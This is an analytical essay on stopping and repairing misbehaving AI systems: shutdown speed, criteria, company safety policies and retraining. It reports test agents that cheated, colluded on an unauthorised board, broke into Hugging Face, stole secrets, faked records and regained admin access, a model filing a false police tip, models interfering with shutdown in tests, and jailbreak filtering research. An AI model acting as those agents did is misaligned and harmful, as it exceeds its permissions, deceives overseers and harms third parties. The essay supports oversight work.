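One of the best-documented fast failures involved ordinary trading software, not AI. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, the program it used to send orders to exchanges began trading shares that no customer had asked for. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, reports that a technician had copied new code to only seven of the program's eight servers, and that the eighth still contained an old function whose check for when to stop buying or selling no longer worked.

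Starting at 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that identified the error. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, the program sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212.

Senior staff noticed the trouble almost at once because large positions were building up at the opening. But they could not quickly tell where the positions came from, and Knight had no procedure for halting the program. Technicians searched for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, effectively a rollback, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running the faulty function too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, after about 45 minutes, it held some $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, on which it lost more than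 $460 million.

Knight's loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, a 30-minute verification window like OpenAI's would have cost about $307 million, two-thirds of the total. This is only an average, because the loss came from the positions Knight was left holding and did not build up evenly. The cost also depends heavily on when the window opens. If someone had acted on the first email, the window would have cost nothing, because it would have ended at 8:31, almost an hour before the market opened.

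Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so they would have passed the limit in about a second, too fast for a person to react but not for an automatic stop.

Knight looked better prepared on paper. Its compliance department had concluded that its controls satisfied the SEC's rule, without considering what would happen if this program malfunctioned. The chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March. Like Alder, Knight had plenty of paperwork, but it had none of the practice that Birch had, at least for this program.

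### The Hugging Face break-in: more than three weeks

OpenAI's agents did their damage more slowly, and the company had several chances to stop them. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat.

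OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

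| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert at OpenAI. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advises that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, OpenAI takes the server that the agents have compromised offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
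| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on one of those servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents suddenly stop |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new monitoring alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents inside its own network |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
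| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack and blocks the test entirely |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that everything using that family of models has shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version from the same family still running and shuts it down |

Hugging Face discovered that it was under attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and that a combination of these signals exposed the break-in. It revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected servers and closed the flaw. But when it published its account on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind the attack, so it could not have asked the developer to switch the model off. Meanwhile, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and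 remained active there until 19 July.

The attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests it had found its weekend response too slow.

At OpenAI, the alert that led to a stop came eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet. Responders took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In those hours, agents read 956 stored keys and other secrets, including some that belonged to the security monitoring tool itself.

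But slow detection is only part of the explanation. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the monitoring worked and responders found both the right test and the message board, but the decision that followed was wrong. On 5 July OpenAI paused a number of evaluations as well as taking the server offline, which is more than Rep. Casar's summary suggests. The pause was too short to help. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and restarted the tests before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing, and within hours agents had found another way out.

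Nobody has shown that either company caused the largest drop in the attack. By early on 12 July, the eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as its most important coordinators had all stopped running. The researchers think an external process probably killed many agents at once, but they do not know what it was. Without this apparent luck, Hugging Face would probably have faced many more agents on 13 July.

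Confirming the shutdown was also slow. OpenAI took four days to report that the whole family of models had stopped, and six more to discover that one version was still running. That version was handling little traffic, and OpenAI does not report any harm from it. These times come from OpenAI because Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the company's response to the incident.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have left ample time for a 30-minute check. However, OpenAI has improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so they might take longer to catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. Agents can also interfere with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated contained passages the agents had faked, though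 only on a small scale.

The incident is also an imperfect guide to products on sale, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full abilities. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. A customer's agent therefore seems much less likely to start such an attack, but stopping one would involve the same stages.

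### The false police tip: a single act

On 18 July, the day before OpenAI began stopping its test runs, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote in a form that it might have information about the case.

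The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune does not report when Anthropic noticed the tip, so it is unclear how much of the delay came before that and how much came after.

A faster shutdown would have made no difference, because the harm was done once the model submitted the form. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent weeks on a false lead, and faster reporting could have shortened that time. The most useful control would have been one applied before the model submitted the form. Anthropic could have let the model read pages but not submit forms, or required a person to approve each submission.

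### Why there is no single plug

Knight's faulty program ran on eight servers, all under the firm's control. A popular AI model runs on far more, often in several countries and on computers that belong to other companies. The financial technology trade article *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, from A-Team Insight, notes that the features that keep a service available also make it hard to stop. If one data centre fails, a well-designed system sends requests to another region and restarts the lost copies of the model there. It may do the same when officials close the data centre.

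The developer of a hosted model can still stop it by refusing requests centrally, whichever server would have handled them. Where a cloud company runs its own copies, that company has to suspend them. Both companies need an up-to-date list of every place where the model runs, and the version that OpenAI found on 29 July shows how easily a place can drop off that list. Even a small failure rate adds up across many sites. If a shutdown order works 99 per cent of the time at each of 20 sites, and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 stop is only about 82 per cent.

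Cutting off the model may not be enough if an agent has already acted through other companies' services. The agent may have logged in to an email account, started a program on a rented server or placed orders that a supplier will fill tomorrow. If Birch's agent has scheduled six hours of refunds at $20,000 an hour, and the staff cut off the model without cancelling them, Birch will still pay out $120,000.

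In such cases, they can cut off the agent's access. A-Team Insight lists the main steps: revoke the agent's credentials (the passwords and keys that let it into other systems), withdraw its permission to use tools, freeze the tasks waiting to run and lock sensitive data. Revoking credentials can work even while the model is running. After Hugging Face revoked credentials, one agent posted on the message board that its key was no longer valid, and another decided to wait for the service to recover.

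However, responders have to find every key. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the first group of agents would not have prevented this. OpenAI's responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 places where the agents had exchanged messages.

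Downloaded copies of open-weight models are the hardest to stop, but they can also be useful to defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, commercial models refused to analyse it because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. The model's developer could not have interrupted this work, and could not interrupt a criminal running the model either.

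A website can stop offering a model's weights for download, which limits new copies but not existing ones. Cloud companies can close the accounts of customers who misuse a model on rented computers. The services that an agent attacks can block it, as Hugging Face did. None of these measures stops a copy running offline on a private machine.

Control over the hardware could in principle stop even that copy. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, for AI chips that would not run without valid authorisation. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to make them much harder to bypass, and governments would have to agree to put them in all the most advanced chips. Chips already sold without the feature would be unaffected.

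A model may also interfere with its own shutdown, as some have in tests. This is a good reason to deny the model access to the shutdown switch and the keys that operate it.

### Which failures a switch can catch

OpenAI's targets allow about an hour between the first suspicion and the decision to stop. With Birch's refund agent, that hour would cost $20,000. At Knight's average rate of loss, it would cost $613 million, more than the firm's total loss. A manual switch is therefore good enough for failures that build up over hours or days, but faster failures need an automatic limit.

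| Kind of failure | How quickly the harm builds up | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent pays false refunds | Over hours | A person with a tested switch |
| Agents break into another company | Over hours or days | A person who acts on an early alert, then checks for leftover copies and keys |
| A program trades by mistake | Within seconds | An automatic limit |
| A model sends a false tip or publishes private data | In a single act | A check before the act |
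| Someone misuses a downloaded model | At any speed | Blocks by cloud companies and by the services under attack |

A person could have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, but there was less time to do so than the three-week timeline suggests. On 11 July, the first command ran on one of Hugging Face's servers less than 12 hours after the first secret was stolen. Over the same day, the share of the message board's active agents that were taking part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Those hours left ample time for a 30-minute check, but a response that waited until Monday morning would have come too late.

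Checking a model's actions before it takes them also slows down legitimate work. If an agent submits 200 forms a day and a person spends one minute approving each, the company needs more than three hours of staff time a day to prevent an error that may never occur. It can reduce this time by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as contacting the police, moving large sums or publishing personal data. But someone has to identify those actions in advance and may miss some. When Anthropic sent a model to random web pages, probably nobody there was thinking of a murder tip line.

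## Can shutdown criteria be set in advance?

An automatic limit works only if someone has chosen a number beforehand and connected it to something that can stop the system. Knight Capital had chosen a limit of $2 million but had not connected it to anything. Choosing the right number is also difficult. Birch's threshold will never trip if it is too high, but if it is too low, it will interrupt a healthy service until the staff learn to ignore it.

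### Reasons to decide early

The most obvious reason to set a shutdown threshold in advance is speed. Birch decided in 20 minutes what took Alder eight hours, because it had already set a threshold. When harm builds up within seconds, a program has to check whether the threshold has been crossed, and it can do that only if the threshold is already set.

Commercial pressure is another reason to set criteria in advance. During an incident, everybody can see what a stop will cost, while the harm is still a guess. People who write the criterion before an incident don't yet know which product it will interrupt. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders let a run continue even though they had found the agents' message board. A rule that unauthorised contact between agents ends a run would not have left that decision to them.

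A known criterion also lets customers arrange a fallback in advance and lets outsiders check afterwards whether the developer kept its word. In the June dispute over Fable, the two sides had no agreed criterion, so they argued about the bypass only after the letter arrived.

Nobody can list every danger in advance. Staff should therefore be required to shut a system down when it crosses a pre-set threshold, but also be free to shut it down when it hasn't crossed one.

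### What a criterion can measure

| What it measures | Example | When it trips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | The American bill's ten deaths or $100 million | After the damage | Useless against irreversible harm |
| Observed behaviour | An agent contacts a website outside its sandbox | During the failure, often before much harm | Legitimate work can look the same, and monitors miss things |
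| Tested capability | A model can design a dangerous pathogen | Before release, or when the developer retests | It covers only abilities that someone thought to test |
| Failure of a safeguard | A monitor stops working, or a way past a filter becomes public | Possibly before any harm | Often nothing dangerous follows |

OpenAI's Control Room applies the last kind of criterion by refusing requests when its own controller breaks down. Such a criterion can take effect very early, but it also means that any failure of the safeguards interrupts the service.

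Tested capability differs from the other criteria because a model that shows a dangerous capability in a test has not yet caused any harm. The natural response is to add safeguards or hold back the release, and a shutdown makes sense mainly if the model is already on sale without those safeguards. Most of the criteria that AI companies have published are based on tested capability. They help a company decide whether to go ahead with a model, but they are much less useful to an engineer who has to decide in an emergency whether to shut one down.

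Criteria can also be combined. An agent that tries to reach the internet should be stopped sooner if tests have shown that it is good at breaking into computers, because it could do more harm.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose an alarm sounds. Let p be the chance that it is real, H the harm a real event would do if nobody intervened, e the share of that harm that stopping the system would prevent, and C the loss that stopping it would cause.

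If the operator leaves the system running, the expected harm is p × H. If the operator stops it, the cost C is certain, and there remains the harm that the stop comes too late to prevent, which is p × (1 − e) × H on average. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

C + p × (1 − e) × H < p × H

which simplifies to

**p × e × H > C**

In an invented example, a stop costs $20 million, a real event would do $2 billion of harm, and a stop would prevent 80 per cent of it. Stopping saves $1.6 billion if the alarm is real. The operator should therefore stop whenever p, the probability that the alarm is real, is above 20 ÷ 1,600, or 1.25 per cent.

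This threshold is so low that staff should leave the system running only if they are at least 98.75 per cent sure that the alarm is false. People who run a profitable service tend to want proof of danger before they interrupt it, but on these numbers they should interrupt it unless they have proof that it is safe. OpenAI has a similar rule for research jobs, which staff must pause if they are still unsure.

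The share of harm that a stop would prevent, e, shrinks while people deliberate. If e falls to 20 per cent after a day of argument, the break-even point rises from 1.25 to 5 per cent. A team that waits until it is certain may be too late to prevent much of the harm.

The break-even point also depends on whose losses count. A developer that would pay for only a tenth of the damage, like the one in the earlier example, has a break-even point of 12.5 per cent, ten times the public's. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the threshold, or at least approve it.

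The rule leads to strange decisions when the possible harm is enormous. With H at $2 trillion, the break-even probability is about one in 80,000, which nobody can distinguish from zero. Staff who followed the rule literally would shut the system down at almost any alarm. Unless they could get far more reliable alarms, the rule would favour not running the system at all.

### Ten needless stops in eleven

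An alarm can classify most days correctly and still be wrong most of the times it sounds. In this example, the invented costs are unchanged and a real event happens on one day in 1,000. The alarm detects 99 per cent of real events and goes off by mistake on 1 per cent of ordinary days.

Over 1,000 days, the operator can expect 0.99 real alarms from the one bad day and 9.99 false alarms from the other 999. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 0.99 ÷ 10.98, or about 9 per cent. Because this is well above 1.25 per cent, the operator should stop the system at every alarm, even though about ten in eleven stops will be unnecessary.

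The policy is still worth the money, since the eleven stops cost about $220 million and prevent about $1.6 billion of harm on average. But it won't feel that way to the people who carry it out. They will get about four alarms a year, and there is a 62 per cent chance that the first five are all false. If they are, the company will have spent $100 million on stopping a system that was working properly, and all the visible evidence will support a manager who proposes relaxing the threshold.

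That manager might even be right, because the calculation depends on how common real events are:

| One real event every | False alarms on ordinary days | Chance that an alarm is real | Worth a $20 million stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 1% | 9% | Yes |
| 10,000 days | 1% | 1% | No |
| 1,000 days | 0.1% | 50% | Yes |
| 10,000 days | 0.1% | 9% | Yes |

The first two rows describe the same alarm and differ only in how rare the danger is. No company knows whether a failure it has never seen comes once in three years or once in 30, so the input that most affects the result is a guess. Cutting false alarms tenfold makes the stop worthwhile at either rate. Because a company can measure its false alarms, reducing them is probably a better use of effort than arguing about the base rate.

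Smaller steps also help, because they give the operator a cheap response to weak evidence. Suppose switching off one tool would cost $1 million and prevent half the harm. By the same rule, this is worth doing once p exceeds 0.1 per cent. A full stop is better only above about 3.2 per cent, where the extra harm it prevents is worth the extra $19 million. The operator could therefore set two thresholds in advance, one for the tool and one for the whole system.

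The operator can also use the small step to gain time for a second check. Suppose staff switch off the tool at every alarm, then run a check that confirms 95 per cent of real events and dismisses 90 per cent of false alarms. In 1,000 days they now make two full stops instead of eleven, and about half of those are for a real event. The total cost of stopping falls from $220 million to $50 million. However, the check wrongly dismisses one real event in 20, which costs an average of $79 million over the same period. The company is still about $90 million better off, but it loses that gain if the delay means that a stop prevents only 75 per cent of the harm instead of 80.

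If a service runs 10,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them each day will raise 100 false alarms, and no operator would shut down the whole service for each one. Halting a single agent causes very little disruption, so a program can do it automatically and leave staff to look for patterns among the halted agents.

Trust in the alarm is the hardest part to engineer. Telling staff at the start that ten in eleven alarms will be false would help them judge the alarm by its expected record, not by the latest false alarm. The company can also get some value from the $20 million a needless stop cost if staff treat it as a drill, timing it and checking that everything restarted.

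### What the companies have promised

The companies' published criteria come mostly from what researchers call frontier safety policies, in which a developer lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards it will have in place if a model reaches them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces the general form to "if-then commitments", under which a developer must have safeguard Y if a model has ability X. People who disagree about whether models will soon have X can still agree on what to do when one does. Twelve companies had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025.

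Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, so it switched on the stronger protections as a precaution. This roughly follows the stopping rule, since the company acted without waiting for proof. The step also caused fairly little disruption, because the model still went on sale.

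The thresholds then became harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. According to Zhang and colleagues, the policy director at METR worried that giving up "binary thresholds" could produce a "frog-boiling effect", where risk rises gradually without any single step setting off an alarm.

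The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. The first covers models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers models that could replace the few specialists able to design new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. The fourth covers automated research. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

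Even this relatively exact criterion needs a lot of interpretation. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined effect is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold increase rather than an 18-fold one. Anthropic revised the threshold in July to make clear that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR's finding that AI help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast therefore would not settle whether the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

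For models that cross the research threshold, the policy requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

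Neither applies if even one careless rival is close behind. Anthropic still promises certain protections, such as filters against weapons requests, and says that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Beyond that, the main consequence is a risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. An outside review is compulsory if the report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out important information, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

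Anthropic argues that a developer who pauses alone lets the least careful company set the pace of development. This is a serious argument against pausing work on new models, but a much weaker one against shutting down a deployed model that has begun to misbehave, because the shutdown prevents that model's harm whatever competitors do. A company could reasonably refuse to pause training alone and still commit to withdrawing a faulty model, but none of the four thresholds is a criterion for withdrawal.

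OpenAI's policy sets thresholds for biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model at the lower of two levels needed adequate safeguards before release, and one at the higher level also needed them during development. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" and commits to sharing information with the appropriate government authorities when a model reaches one, which may lead to a shutdown but does not itself stop the model.

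All three companies are also bound, at least morally, by a stronger promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 developers agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the 20 had not published the framework they promised in Seoul.

### The EU Code and China's four phases

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to show that they meet the binding duties in the AI Act. Signatories define risk tiers based on what their models can do. They must include at least one tier beyond current models and estimate when their models will reach it, which gives the authorities time to prepare.

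Under the Code, "trigger points", such as a certain amount of training or a wider group of users, lead to a further evaluation. Serious incidents lead to a report, due within two days if critical infrastructure has suffered serious and irreversible disruption and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The closest thing to a shutdown criterion is the rule that a signatory may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, and must otherwise take measures that can include withdrawing the model. However, the signatory itself sets the threshold for acceptable risk and decides whether it has crossed it.

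China's approach to AI emergencies builds on its system for earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency response into four phases, and in September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued a voluntary guide that applies those phases to generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

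| Phase | Purpose | What Zhang and colleagues propose for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make emergencies less likely and plan the response | Safeguards tied to capability thresholds |
| Monitoring and early warning | Detect an emergency early | Regular tests for dangerous abilities, and a watch for AI systems that copy themselves |
| Response and rescue | Contain the emergency | Suspend or restrict access to critically dangerous models |
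| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from what happened | Investigations that don't assign blame, and exercises based on past incidents |

Zhang and colleagues place capability thresholds in the first two phases. Shutdown belongs to the third, where they propose an action but no numerical threshold for triggering it. They acknowledge this emphasis, comparing their interest to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. A criterion based on severity has the opposite problem, because officials can grade an incident only after it has begun.

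Chinese officials have already restricted one AI system without a numerical threshold. Early in 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. A national response team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails and important business data. Regulators limited its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. An industry alliance advised organisations to monitor for abnormal behaviour and "shut down" risks as soon as they found them. The alliance specified an action and a kind of evidence, but left each organisation to decide what counts as abnormal.

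Set side by side, the frameworks contain few criteria that force anyone to stop anything:

| Framework | What sets it off | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with a clear lead or uniformly careful rivals | A model crosses the research threshold | Action: delay until the safeguards are good enough |
| Anthropic, otherwise | A model crosses any of the four thresholds | Some set protections, but mainly a published review |
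| OpenAI (April 2025) | A model reaches one of two levels of dangerous ability | Action: safeguards before release, or during development |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level | Planned safeguards and notice to government |
| EU Code, risk tiers | The company finds the risk unacceptable | Action: reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model |
| EU Code, trigger points and incidents | A training milestone, or serious harm | Review or report |
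| China's TC260 guide | An incident, graded by severity | Recommended steps only |

### A limit based on prediction

Even with better tests, capability thresholds can miss some abilities, because a developer tests only for those it has thought of. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that does not depend on listing abilities in advance.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A perplexity of two means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

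Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from improvements in this figure. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about two if the logarithm is natural, but admits not knowing what they will be. Under the proposal, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Then they would set the next limit.

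OpenAI made its case with figures that Pachocki acknowledged give competitors a clearer view of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders broadened the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that each step up would require safeguards first.

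One clear advantage of perplexity over a cap on computing power is that it reflects gains in efficiency. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a fixed amount of computing produces a more capable model every year. However, Barnett and colleagues rate compute thresholds as free of technical hurdles, while measurable capability thresholds still need significant work.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss covers only pretraining, and developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning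 model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability, so a limit on loss would have treated them the same. By Lorica's account, Kaplan also warns that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the perplexity of each token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 140. If one divides the passage into 140 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.7, and only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this particular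 distortion.

Deliberate cheating is harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its measured perplexity is infinite and it would pass under any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company might train on data that worsens the score more subtly, or switch to a training method that has no agreed way to calculate perplexity. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

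Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while the limit holds, researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and that a company that broke the agreement, or a thief, could catch up very quickly. They think further training may already be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the proposal because even a flawed common standard would slow things down and could be amended. They would also add restrictions on research into training methods.

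These objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but weaker against using it alongside capability tests, which is closer to what Pachocki proposed. A low loss could require a developer to look for abilities it had not thought of, and a bad result on any of the tests could require it to stop, regardless of the loss. Someone would have to rule on disputed measurements, and Pachocki did not specify who. The limit also would not help with a model already in use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had finished pretraining, so nothing they did there would have changed their perplexity.

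## Does emergency retraining repair a fault?

A shutdown threshold can specify when a model must stop, but not how to return it to service. Suppose the model behind Birch's refund agent has learned to approve a refund for anyone who complains angrily enough. The developer can repair this in five ways.

The developer can change the system prompt, the standing instructions that most services place ahead of every conversation. For example, the developer or Birch could add a line telling the model to look for a returned item first. The developer can also update a filter, a separate program that inspects requests or answers and blocks those that match a known problem, or roll back to an earlier version of the model. It can train the model further on corrective examples, such as a few hundred angry complaints paired with the right response. It can also return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights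 saved partway through training, and redo the rest of the training with different material. In the extreme case, it trains the model again from scratch.

Only the last two options in the table give the main model new weights, because only they train it. A new instruction changes only the text the model receives. A filter may be a small model with its own weights, but retraining it doesn't change the main model. A rollback replaces the current weights with a set that already exists. The times in the table are rough and leave out most of the testing.

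| Repair | Time | Depth | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Minutes to hours | The fault stays in the model | The model sometimes ignores them |
| Updated filter | Hours to weeks | The fault stays behind the filter | Variants get through, or harmless requests don't |
| Rollback | Hours to a day or so | Removes whatever the update introduced | The older version may share the fault |
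| Further training | Hours to days | Changes behaviour, perhaps only on the surface | The fault hides or returns |
| Earlier checkpoint, or from scratch | Days to months | Can remove the cause, if the developer knows it | The same cause gets in again |

These belong to the wider set of deployment corrections, and a developer will often use several in turn, starting with the fastest.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

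OpenAI did this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like being agreed with, so these ratings can favor flattery. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback.

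The tests before launch missed the fault for a related reason. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but a model that flatters people will do well on a test of whether they like it. The automated behaviour tests also looked good, but none of those required for launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable test results instead.

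| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The change of instructions was a stopgap that removed much of the harm while engineers prepared the rollback. The rollback worked because the previous version lacked the fault, but users also lost any improvements in the update. The rollback took a whole day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. That is twice the 12 hours the Future of Life Institute later asked companies about, although a company facing a more serious fault than flattery would presumably accept more disruption to go faster.

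OpenAI handled the emergency without retraining. By 29 April users already had the older model back, while OpenAI was still testing fixes and planning changes to its training methods. If a good earlier version exists, the developer can take its time training new weights. Retraining becomes urgent when the earlier versions have the same fault, or when customers need an ability that only the faulty version has.

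### Updating a filter after a handful of attacks

If people have found a way to misuse a model, a new filter may be enough. The best-known evidence is from November 2024, so it concerns older models. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. They argued that since determined attackers had broken even strong defences within hours of release, developers should also practise blocking each new kind of attack soon after it appears.

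Researchers took six kinds of jailbreak and gave the defender one successful example of each. A separate language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers trained a filter on these imitations and on ordinary harmless questions. Averaged over three models, the filter cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack by a factor of more than 240. For variants it had not been trained on, such as requests in Morse code when the example had used a simpler cipher, the factor was more than 15.

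Of every 1,000 attacks that would have worked before, about four still worked if they were of a kind the filter had seen, and about 64 if they were variants of those kinds. Someone who wants one harmful answer and can try hundreds of times will probably get it, so the filter is much better at reducing the volume of misuse than at preventing a single catastrophic answer. The experiment also assumed that somebody would notice a successful attack, and it did not count the time that takes.

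Peng and colleagues set the filter to refuse about as many harmless requests as before, but Anthropic did not manage that with its new classifier for Fable.

### Retraining with a few good examples

A filter can't do much about a model that misbehaves without being provoked. The main experiments on retraining concern emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to many kinds of bad behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. After they trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

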